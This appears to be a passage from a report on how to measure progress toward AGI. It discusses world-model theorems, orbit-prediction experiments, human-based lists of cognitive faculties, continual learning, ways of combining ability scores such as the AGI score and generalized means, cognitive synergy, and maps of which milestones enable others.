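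The extension to hidden states holds only if the goals refer to the true state of the environment, which the agent may be unable to see. Cifuentes considers an agent to which every state looks the same. This agent could achieve a goal without ever finding out that it had. If the goals referred to its observations instead, it could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying environment. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly. It is therefore still unclear how much of a hidden world a general agent must model.

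Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is good at every goal up to a certain depth. They prove that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses each action from the current state alone will break the regret bound on some sufficiently long goal.

They therefore consider an agent that is good only at certain goals, and prove that it must have an accurate model of the steps those goals depend on. An agent that shops online has to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never needs. This seems a more realistic picture of general agents, whose world models may be accurate only where their work depends on it.

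A general agent may also have to cope with changes to its environment, which takes more knowledge. Suppose an agent knows that two things always occur together but not which causes the other. Richens and colleagues show that it could still achieve any goal in its usual environment. But if someone intervened on one of the two, the agent would need to know which causes the other to predict the result.

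### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The theorem applies to agents with many goals. A system with a single task can do extremely well without learning the mechanism behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found this with planetary orbits. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a neural network to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had never seen.

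Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. If it had, it should have been able to learn to predict forces from only a few examples, but its predictions were poor after some additional training on forces. Next they applied software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers to the network's predictions for five groups of solar systems. The software produced five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three didn't include distance. When they did the same with a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, they recovered Newton's law every time.

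The same thing happened with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to continue the game.

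This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the orbit network had no actions to choose and only one task. The two papers also use "world model" in different senses. Richens and colleagues require only accurate predictions of the next state, which the orbit network came close to providing. Vafa and colleagues were looking for an underlying mechanism that would also help with new questions. Others use the term even more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it now also covers video generators and learned simulators. A company's announcement that its AI has a world model may therefore be little evidence that the AI meets the theorem's requirement.

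In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the failure on how Vafa and colleagues had presented the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without telling the network which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from small errors.

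What the network learned depended on how much of the orbit it could see. When it saw the last 100 positions, its internal activity closely matched the dimensions of the planet's elliptical path, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. Its activity closely matched the gravitational force when it saw only the last two positions. The network that had learned ellipses made the better long-range predictions.

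These matches are limited evidence. Researchers may be able to read a quantity from a network's activity even if the network never uses it, which is one reason Vafa and colleagues tested behavior instead. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they already knew Newton's law needs no more than two.

The experiments suggest that predicting orbits doesn't require Newton's law, but that a wider range of tasks could require it. For example, an agent that had to steer a spacecraft couldn't just extend the current ellipse, because firing the engine changes it.

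### Learning from the human example

Mathematicians have proved nothing comparable about most of the abilities people associate with intelligence, such as attention or social understanding. For these, researchers rely on findings from human psychology and neuroscience.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, proposes ten *cognitive faculties* that a general AI system should have.

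| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | taking in and interpreting images, sounds and text |
| Generation | producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | keeping and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | knowing and monitoring one's own thinking |
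| Executive functions | planning, resisting impulses and switching approach |
| Problem solving | finding solutions in particular domains |
| Social cognition | interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

Burnell and colleagues treat the first eight abilities as building blocks and the last two as combinations of them. The list describes what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. For instance, a system needs to remember things, but its memory need not resemble a brain's.

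They propose to measure a system in three steps:

1. Test it on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have kept out of its training data and that an independent party has checked.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and present the ten results side by side as a profile.

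The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to design tests for the five faculties where the gap in testing is largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues are fairly cautious in claiming that these faculties are necessary. They "hypothesize" that the ten faculties capture the key abilities a general system needs, and they expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some tasks that most people can do. But they also think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and they say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

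*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also bases its list on human abilities, but the list is different. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analyzing which scores tend to correlate when people take many different tests. Its ten domains include mathematics and speed, which Burnell and colleagues don't count as separate faculties. It has no domain for metacognition or social cognition, although it includes understanding other people's mental states under reasoning.

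The differences between the lists suggest that the human evidence doesn't determine a unique one. Each list depends partly on how researchers divide up the mind. The theory that Hendrycks and colleagues use is also limited because it rests on differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would not show up in it, however essential it was.

Some researchers instead name whatever they think current systems lack. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has mentioned continual learning, long-term planning and consistency across tasks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long emphasized understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes world modeling as a crucial missing piece. Some form of memory comes up especially often. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5, both scored zero on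 storing new long-term memories.

However, an ability that current AI systems lack isn't always necessary for AGI. Most lack a sense of smell, and few people consider that an obstacle. These lists are good evidence of what experts find frustrating about current systems, but each item still needs an argument that a general system could not do without it.

One objection to such lists is that people may have abilities that general intelligence doesn't require. Evolution shaped the human mind for survival, with a brain of limited size and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so the human mind is the natural place to look.

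People are a good place to start, but we can't tell from a single working example which of its parts are essential. Human abilities are together enough for general intelligence. To find out whether one of them is necessary, we would have to see what happens without it.

People who have been blind from birth are generally intelligent, so general intelligence doesn't require sight. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could still hold a conversation and did well on intelligence tests, but he could not live independently. Whether general intelligence requires the ability to form such memories therefore depends on whether the term means reasoning well in the moment or managing the full range of things people do.

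AGI would have to do most cognitive tasks that people do, and people have designed most of those tasks around human abilities. Many jobs, for example, assume that a worker will remember what happened last week. Human abilities are therefore a better guide to what AGI needs than to what intelligence in general needs. They are a much poorer guide to superintelligence, which may need abilities that no person has.

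### Continual learning and its substitutes

*Continual learning* means acquiring new knowledge and skills during use and keeping them. Most language models don't do this by themselves, because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after release. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each request starts from scratch, and the model can use only its weights and the text it is given. Without some added form of memory, a model doing a job would retain nothing from previous days' work.

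There are good reasons to think that an AGI would need to learn continually. Morris and colleagues point out that developers can't prepare a system in advance for every use. The world-model theorem also shows that an agent can be reliably good at long tasks only if it has an accurate model of the relevant part of the world. Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn that model beforehand, the agent will have to learn some of it as it works.

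These arguments show that the system has to retain and use what it learns, but not that it has to do so by changing its weights. Developers have found several other ways.

The simplest is a longer *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The model can then reread everything that has happened so far and learn a good deal from it, as GPT-3 did when it picked up new tasks from a few examples. But the window eventually fills up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the limit for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as 128,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words. Some later models accept a million tokens. An agent that read and wrote 100,000 tokens each working day would fill that larger window in two weeks.

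Models may also use long contexts badly. *AI-native Memory* (2024) reported that the models of the time could effectively use much less text than their official limits suggested, and struggled to find information in a long text and reason about it at the same time. Newer models do better, so these results are weak evidence of today's limits. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) still predicts that relying on longer contexts alone will become a bottleneck on long tasks.

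Another option is to store notes outside the model. The system saves useful information, searches it later and copies the relevant parts into the context. This removes the fixed limit on size, but the notes need maintenance. According to *Continual Learning in Transition*, as the store grows, outdated documents come to dominate the search results, poor-quality entries pile up, and the system becomes less consistent across sessions. A good memory system therefore also has to decide what to delete. Burnell and colleagues similarly include forgetting among the abilities that are part of memory.

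Notes work best for things people can put into words, such as a customer's preference for email. But a radiologist who has spent years looking at X-rays has learned to notice things she could not fully explain to a replacement. A model that works only from notes may have trouble acquiring that kind of skill.

Developers can also retrain the model on what has happened since its release. This changes the weights, so it can in principle teach skills as well as facts. But the developer decides when to retrain and which data to use. A model that misunderstands a company's procedures will keep doing so until the next version, and perhaps longer if the developer never sees the mistake. New training can also damage older abilities, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes a possible compromise called test-time training, which updates some of the weights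 while the model is in use.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". In their view, developers use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses, as when a very long context replaces long-term memory. The result can look like general ability, but it is expensive and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience, so they test each underlying ability separately.

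Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They acknowledge that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But it fits the definition of AGI better, because AGI is defined by what a system can do. If a system with notes remembered everything a human colleague would and improved just as much with practice, it would be odd to deny that it was AGI just because it kept its memories in notes.

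By 2026 the substitutes had become a normal part of AI systems. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes a general shift toward keeping more of what systems learn in external memory and context, and less in the weights. The surrounding software can matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar puzzles with software that managed its context than with the standard setup. But doing well on puzzles is very different from learning a job over several months. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues wrote that many current systems still learned only during training or within their context, and that truly adaptable systems should be able to keep what they learn.

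A direct test of whether a substitute is good enough would compare AI systems with new employees. Researchers could give both the same unfamiliar job for six months, with the same documents and note-taking tools. Regular tests on new cases would show how much each improved, and whether the AI still remembered its early lessons at the end. The job should include skills that are hard to put into words, because those are where notes are most likely to fail. Erasing the AI's notes partway through would show how much of its improvement had come from them.

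If the AI improved as much as the employees did across many kinds of work, there would be little reason to think AGI requires learning through the weights. Suppose instead that it stopped improving after a few weeks, while an otherwise identical system with regularly updated weights kept getting better. That would be strong evidence that these particular notes were not enough, though a better form of external memory might be enough.

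## Combining necessary abilities into one measure of progress

An AI system usually does well on some necessary abilities and badly on others, so measuring its overall progress requires a formula for combining the results. Depending on the formula, the same test results can put GPT-5 at 58%, 24% or 0% of the way to AGI.

### The AGI score

The best-known attempt is the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in October 2025. They count a system as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base the score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, one standard version of which lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and built their own ten from the rest. Each of the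 ten counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
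| Working memory | keep track of a list of numbers while it changes | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address that the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognize a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
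| Speed | copy text quickly, react to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57 or 58** |

GPT-5 has two totals because the paper's summary gives it 5 points for working memory, while the detailed results add up to 4. The calculations below use 5.

The framework describes tasks and gives sample questions rather than setting a fixed exam. People grade each system by hand, using the best tests they can find, so two graders could give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions, in case a developer has trained its model on the originals.

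Most abilities have several subtests with their own points. GPT-5 earned all six of its auditory points for transcribing speech and for the quality of its voice, and none for keeping a rhythm or judging music. A zero on a subtest doesn't always mean that the system can't do the task at all. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. Yet Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that it hallucinated on a little over 30% of the questions in a test of this, so most of its responses were free of the problem. (Adam Khoja is also one of the people behind the AGI score.)

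In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5, so the published totals are a poor guide to the best current systems.

### Why an average conflicts with necessity

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its performance, however good the other parts are. Khoja and Hiscott likewise write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. But the AGI score is an average, so an extra point for mathematics makes up for a point lost for memory. *Compensability* is the extent to which a formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, and an average allows this fully.

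A system that gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on storing new memories has an AGI score of 90%, the same as a system that gets 90% on all ten. If every ability is necessary, the first system is not an AGI and might be of little use in any job that lasts longer than a day. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, warn that such a system would suffer from a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores beside the total.

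The conflict mostly disappears near the top of the scale. A system with a total above 90% can't have a zero on any ability, and one with 95% must have at least half the points on every ability. A score of 95% would therefore be much more informative than 58%, because far fewer ability profiles could produce it. Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

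Fixing the list of abilities in advance also helps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this prevents anyone from dropping an ability after seeing a system do badly on it, so a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient selection. The review adds that the score measures coverage of the ten areas and doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions.

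The weights are another weak point. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, though few people would consider the two equally important to general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten broad abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

### Penalizing uneven abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but replaces the average with a *generalized mean*, whose exponent p controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is:

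AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. A system with only two abilities, one at 90% and one at 10%, shows the effect:

| Exponent p | Name | Result for 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic mean | 50% |
| 0 | geometric mean | 30% |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 18% |
| toward −∞ | minimum | 10% |

A balanced system with 50% on both abilities would get 50% in every row. (The formula doesn't work at p = 0, where the geometric mean takes its place. To calculate that, multiply the n scores together and take the nth root.)

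The minimum fits the idea of necessity best, because no strength can make up for the weakest ability. But progress on the other abilities doesn't raise it, so Fourati considers it impractical. He instead calculates the generalized mean for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This average, which he calls the area under the curve (AUC), is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's ten scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so the zero for storing memories would make it zero however good the other nine were. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a floor of one millionth.

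The other nine scores multiply to about 0.00907. With Fourati's floor, the geometric mean is therefore:

(0.00907 × 0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 0.16, or 16%

With a floor of 0.01 it is:

(0.00907 × 0.01)^(1/10) ≈ 0.39, or 39%

Both calculations use the same GPT-5 test results and differ only in the constant. Fourati's paper defines scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where the same floor of one millionth would give about 10%, but his published 16% comes from a scale from 0 to 1.

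The floor also changes the AUC. The first two columns below give Fourati's results, and the last column gives the results of his formula with a floor of 0.01.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 52% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% | 39% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% | 9% |
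| AUC | 7% | 24% | 36% |

Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest ability a test could detect. By that standard, one millionth is far too small. Hendrycks and colleagues score each ability in whole points out of ten, so the lowest score above zero is one point, or 0.1. A model that stored new memories 5% as well as a person would probably get zero. With a floor of 0.1, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 50%, close to its ordinary average.

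In support of the AUC, Fourati notes that GPT-5's AUC of 24% is closer than its ordinary average of 58% to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's AUC of 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a collection of hard reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because percentages from different tests have no common unit. Scores on an easier set of puzzles would have been closer to the ordinary average.

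A strict formula also magnifies any mistake about which abilities are necessary. When Fourati combined GPT-5's auditory subtests with a weighted geometric mean, its score for auditory processing fell from 60% to about 1%, because GPT-5 scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and telling speech sounds apart. But many people who can't keep a beat are clearly generally intelligent. Including an unnecessary ability lowers an average by a few points at most, but it can bring a geometric or harmonic mean close to zero.

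The same thing happens with hard tests. Fourati also lists results for several models on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2% against 56.5%, but a lower harmonic mean, 11% against 17%. One reason is GPT-5.1's serious weakness at understanding computer screens, where it scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Another is a trivial difference on a set of very difficult mathematics contest problems, where GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. Matching Claude's 1.6% would raise GPT-5.1's harmonic mean from 11% to 14%, although an AGI that only matched ordinary people wouldn't need to solve any of these problems.

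### How tasks use the abilities

How much a high score in one ability should offset a low score in another depends on how real tasks use the abilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system's score for an ability is its chance of getting right the part of a task that needs that ability.

If each task used only one ability, and tasks were spread evenly over all ten, the ordinary average would be the right measure, and GPT-5 would complete 58% of tasks. If every task used all ten abilities, the chance of success would be the ten scores multiplied together, and GPT-5 would complete none. If tasks used only knowledge, writing and mathematics, it would complete 0.9 × 1 × 1, or 90%.

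Tasks differ in how much they depend on each ability. Answering a factual question requires remembering little new information, while managing a project for six months requires remembering a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues note that complex tasks rarely use one ability alone. For example, understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. This favors a formula that penalizes imbalance between abilities, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty should be.

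Researchers could settle that by measuring the separate abilities of many systems, having the same systems do several hundred real jobs, and seeing which exponent best predicted the results. The best exponent might well differ from one type of job to another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a score can describe how a system did on certain tests without predicting anything else. To count as a predictor, a score has to be checked against results that its designers didn't use to build it. Neither the AGI score nor Fourati's AUC has passed such a check.

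Burnell and colleagues report a profile with a separate score for each of the ten faculties instead of combining them into one number. They single out systems that score above the human median on all ten. This is a minimum rule, since a system fails it by scoring below the median on even one faculty.

Matching the median person on all ten faculties is also a higher standard than it looks. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all ten. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would pass (assuming the scores follow a bell curve). A system that just met this standard would be more balanced than the great majority of people. Testing whether an AI is as general as a typical person would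 require comparing its weakest faculties with a typical person's weakest faculties.

Even with a profile, Burnell and colleagues still have to combine results within each faculty, because it includes many tasks. One option they mention is adding up the results, which would let strength on one task hide weakness on another.

### Tricky cognitive synergy

All these measures depend on the assumption that a system with most of the necessary abilities will do noticeably better than a system with few. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggest in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that this may be false. They were working on OpenCog, a design that combines several memory systems, each with its own way of learning.

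AGI researchers could broadly agree on tests for a finished AGI, such as earning a university degree in the same way as a human student, but not on a test for being halfway there. Candidates included walking into an unfamiliar house and making coffee, answering questions about a story, and learning an arbitrary video game. For each test, some researchers thought it captured the core of the problem, while others thought a narrow program could be built to pass it.

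Their explanation has two parts. The first is *cognitive synergy*, the idea that general intelligence comes from components that depend on one another. If an AGI needs ten components, a system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly be able to do anything.

The second part, which makes the synergy "tricky", is that for any given task, some much simpler program will do better than an AGI with only six of its ten components. Goertzel and Wigmore argue that a component of an AGI is more complicated and harder to build than one designed to work alone, because it has to work with many others as well as solve its own problems. They thought this was true based on their experience with OpenCog. If so, narrow programs would do better on every intermediate test, and a team that was most of the way to AGI would have few good results to show.

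They didn't claim to have proved any of this. They doubted that AGI has exactly ten clearly separate components, and thought there were probably many ways to build it.

In the discussion that followed, Russell Wallace, a member of an AGI mailing list, proposed combining many different tests because no single test can measure generality. Goertzel replied that different weights would put different systems ahead, a problem the AGI score later had too. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, wanted developers to show both a system's skill and how the system had learned it. Goertzel objected that developers could program in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually.

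A milder version of the idea follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a task needs ten components, each has the same independent chance of working, and the task fails if any component fails.

| Chance that each component works | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The components improve steadily, but success on the whole task stays close to zero for a long time and then rises quickly. A test of the whole task would therefore give very little warning, while separate tests of the components would give much more, provided someone had identified them correctly.

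Fourati's measure can jump in a similar way. He considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% instead of 0% for storing memories. Its ordinary average would go from 58% to 61%, while its AUC would more than double, from 24% to about 55%. So a system with an AUC of 24% may be only one improvement away from a much higher score. To judge how close a system is to general intelligence, we need to know how hard its remaining gaps are to close. Khoja and Hiscott try to estimate this, and conclude that ordinary engineering will probably close all of GPT-5's gaps except continual learning, which they expect to need a breakthrough.

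### Do steady gains count against it?

Large language models have improved steadily for years. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153 in November 2025. The next five models to set a record, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each added roughly one to three points. If these models are unfinished AGIs, they can do far more than Goertzel and Wigmore would have predicted. GPT-5, for example, was useful for a wide range of work despite having no measurable long-term memory storage and serious weaknesses in vision.

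The claim that narrow programs would beat a partial AGI on every test is also false if GPT-3 counts as a partial AGI. A chess engine still beats a language model at chess, but GPT-3 did far better on Winograd schemas than the specialized programs that had entered the 2016 competition.

A defender of the hypothesis could deny that it does. Perhaps language models are a different kind of system that will stop improving before becoming general, and the real partial AGIs are still unimpressive. Or perhaps most benchmarks test one or two abilities at a time, so an index made from them would rise smoothly even if the systems tested could not combine ten abilities.

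Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, give the second reply some support. A system has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and plan its actions, all without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

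Anyone relying on ARC-AGI-3 alone in the spring would have thought these systems were nowhere near solving it. The later results are consistent with small improvements to several components combining to produce a large rise in success, but they may also have other causes, such as training aimed at this kind of puzzle. Preserving the model's reasoning clearly helped, though Astra solved most of the benchmark without that component.

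The strong version of tricky cognitive synergy therefore looks wrong for language models. The milder version, in which tasks that combine many abilities remain too hard until late, is quite plausible.

The strong version also has a problem that no benchmark can fix. It predicts that a team on the right path will have poor results until shortly before it succeeds, but a team on a hopeless path will have poor results too. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, so we would learn almost nothing from years of failure about which path a team was on. Goertzel and Wigmore insist that they want a good test of partial progress and are not trying to avoid one. Even so, any project could use their argument to excuse a lack of results.

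A team could make the hypothesis testable by stating in advance which components its design needs, how to tell whether each one works, and which abilities should appear once, for example, the eighth is in place. If that component worked and nothing improved, the result would count against the design. Once the system performed well, the team could also switch off one component at a time. Losing one should damage many apparently unrelated abilities if the system has cognitive synergy, but only one or two if it is a collection of separate programs.

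## Mapping which abilities make others possible

A combined score shows how large an AI system's gaps are, but not whether closing one gap would help close others. For example, storing new memories and reacting quickly fall under abilities that each count for a tenth of the AGI score. Yet being able to store new memories, unlike reacting faster, would probably let a system learn many new things. Some researchers have therefore tried to map which abilities depend on which.

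### How milestones become canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, look for milestones that underpin many others, so that reaching one gives early warning of wider progress. They call these milestones *canaries*, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts name the milestones that lie between today's AI and some future event.
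2. Experts draw an arrow from each milestone to every other milestone that it would help to reach.
3. The milestones with unusually many outgoing arrows become canaries. So does any bottleneck, a milestone that offers the only route to an important later one.

They tried the method on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. HLMI is close to AGI but leaves out abilities that no job requires.

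The first step used interviews that Cremer had conducted with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. More than half worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the others included psychologists, philosophers, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Cremer asked them about the limits of *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, including what it would never be able to do. She didn't ask them for a route to HLMI, which is outside anyone's training.

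Each limitation then became a milestone. If an expert thought that networks couldn't reason about causes, for example, causal reasoning went on the list. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020), an earlier version of the work, lists 34 milestones, from grammar to conscious perception. Not all of them are plausible requirements for HLMI. For example, a system could do every job well without interpretability, which means that people can understand what goes on inside a network.

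An arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely, so the first is a precursor in this report's terms. The method also allows a stricter kind of arrow for necessary conditions.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew all the arrows themselves instead of assembling a group of experts, and they present the result as one of many possible maps. The canaries therefore reflect the views of only these two researchers, although the milestones reflect the views of 25 people.

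One of the canaries is *flexible memory*, the ability to store knowledge in a form that the system can find, reuse and update. It has five outgoing arrows:

- **Reinterpretation.** To revise an old conclusion, a system first has to retrieve it.
- **Learning from changing data.** The system has to find and correct what it stored earlier.
- **Continual learning.** The same reasoning applies.
- **Navigating brittle environments**, where rewards may come long after the actions that earned them. The system has to remember what it did.
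- **Analogical reasoning.** Comparing a new case with an old one requires some record of the old one.

The number of arrows depends on how finely the experts divide the milestones. Learning from changing data and continual learning are almost the same, and Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that several milestones may describe a single problem. If we merge these two, flexible memory has four outgoing arrows, or three if we also merge reinterpretation with them.

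Counting arrows also ignores their strength. The map is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a type of diagram whose arrows can have weights, but the arrows in this one are unweighted. A milestone that slightly helps five others would outrank one that is essential to two.

The 2020 version names two canaries, flexible memory and symbol-like representations. The 2021 version, based on interviews with the same number of experts, adds a third, positing unobservables. The same two researchers changed their list within a year, so a different group would probably have produced a different list.

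### Checking the canaries against later systems

The map can now be compared with the systems of 2025 and 2026, but only roughly, because none of the canaries came with a test for whether a system had reached it.

| Canary | Reached by 2026? | Did the dependent abilities follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol-like representations | unclear | grammar and mathematics did; flexible memory did only in part |
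| Flexible memory | partly, through long contexts and stored notes | exploring unfamiliar puzzles did; continual learning mostly did not |
| Positing unobservables | depends on the system and the task | unclear for causal reasoning |

*Symbol-like representations* break an input into separate parts that a system can label and recombine, much as algebra lets x stand for any number. Cremer and Whittlestone expected them to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. GPT-3 could already write short articles in 2020. By 2025, GPT-5 had full marks on the AGI score for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories.

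It is unclear whether the canary itself appeared. Neural networks may have learned symbol-like representations, with grammar and mathematics following as the map predicted, or they may manage grammar and mathematics without such representations, in which case those arrows were wrong. Either way, the canary could not have given much warning, because it is defined by what happens inside a system, and most people would have noticed the good grammar first. To be useful, a canary must be detectable before the abilities it is supposed to predict.

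Flexible memory is easier to check. Long contexts and external notes already provide part of it. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested studying whether better memory structures improve performance in brittle environments, and a comparison using the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles comes close to this. GPT-6 Astra did much better on them with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

This supports the arrow from memory to brittle environments, although the software may have helped in other ways too. It also suggests the arrow marks a precursor rather than a necessary condition, since Astra did fairly well without the extra memory.

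The map was also right about continual learning. Flexible memory and continual learning have both remained incomplete, as the arrow between them would suggest. But this was easy to predict, because a system that can't store anything new can't keep learning, which makes the arrow close to true by definition.

*Positing unobservables* means using concepts that don't appear directly in the input, such as a person's intentions or the number of objects in a scene. On the map, it helps with causal reasoning. Gravity is a good test case because nobody can see a force. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network never learned the law of gravity, but Liu and colleagues found signs of the gravitational force in a similar network. Whether a network posits something unobservable can therefore depend on details of its training, so labeling this ability "reached" or "not reached" is too simple.

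The record doesn't refute the map, mostly because the milestones are too vague for any result to refute. Cremer and Whittlestone say the way to measure the method's accuracy would be to track its predictions over time. That would require a test for the milestone at each end of every arrow, and an estimate of how long the second milestone should take to follow the first.

### Why experts draw different maps

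Cremer and Whittlestone cite an earlier survey in which many different relationships between AI milestones seemed plausible to experts. Cremer's interviews help to explain why. She traced much of the disagreement among the 25 experts to five open questions:

- **Abstraction:** do neural networks form abstract concepts?
- **Generalization:** does their success on new examples show that they can generalize much more widely?
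- **Explanatory models:** can deep learning produce models that explain the world as well as predict it, and does intelligence require them?
- **Planning:** will the ability to plan emerge by itself under the right training?
- **Intervention:** does a system have to act on the world to learn how it works?

The more optimistic experts thought reasoning and planning might emerge from more data and computing power. They found it plausible that researchers had already made all the basic discoveries. The more pessimistic experts, who often drew on what they knew about animal intelligence, expected that essential insights were still missing. Each side believed its own view better accounted for the uncertainty.

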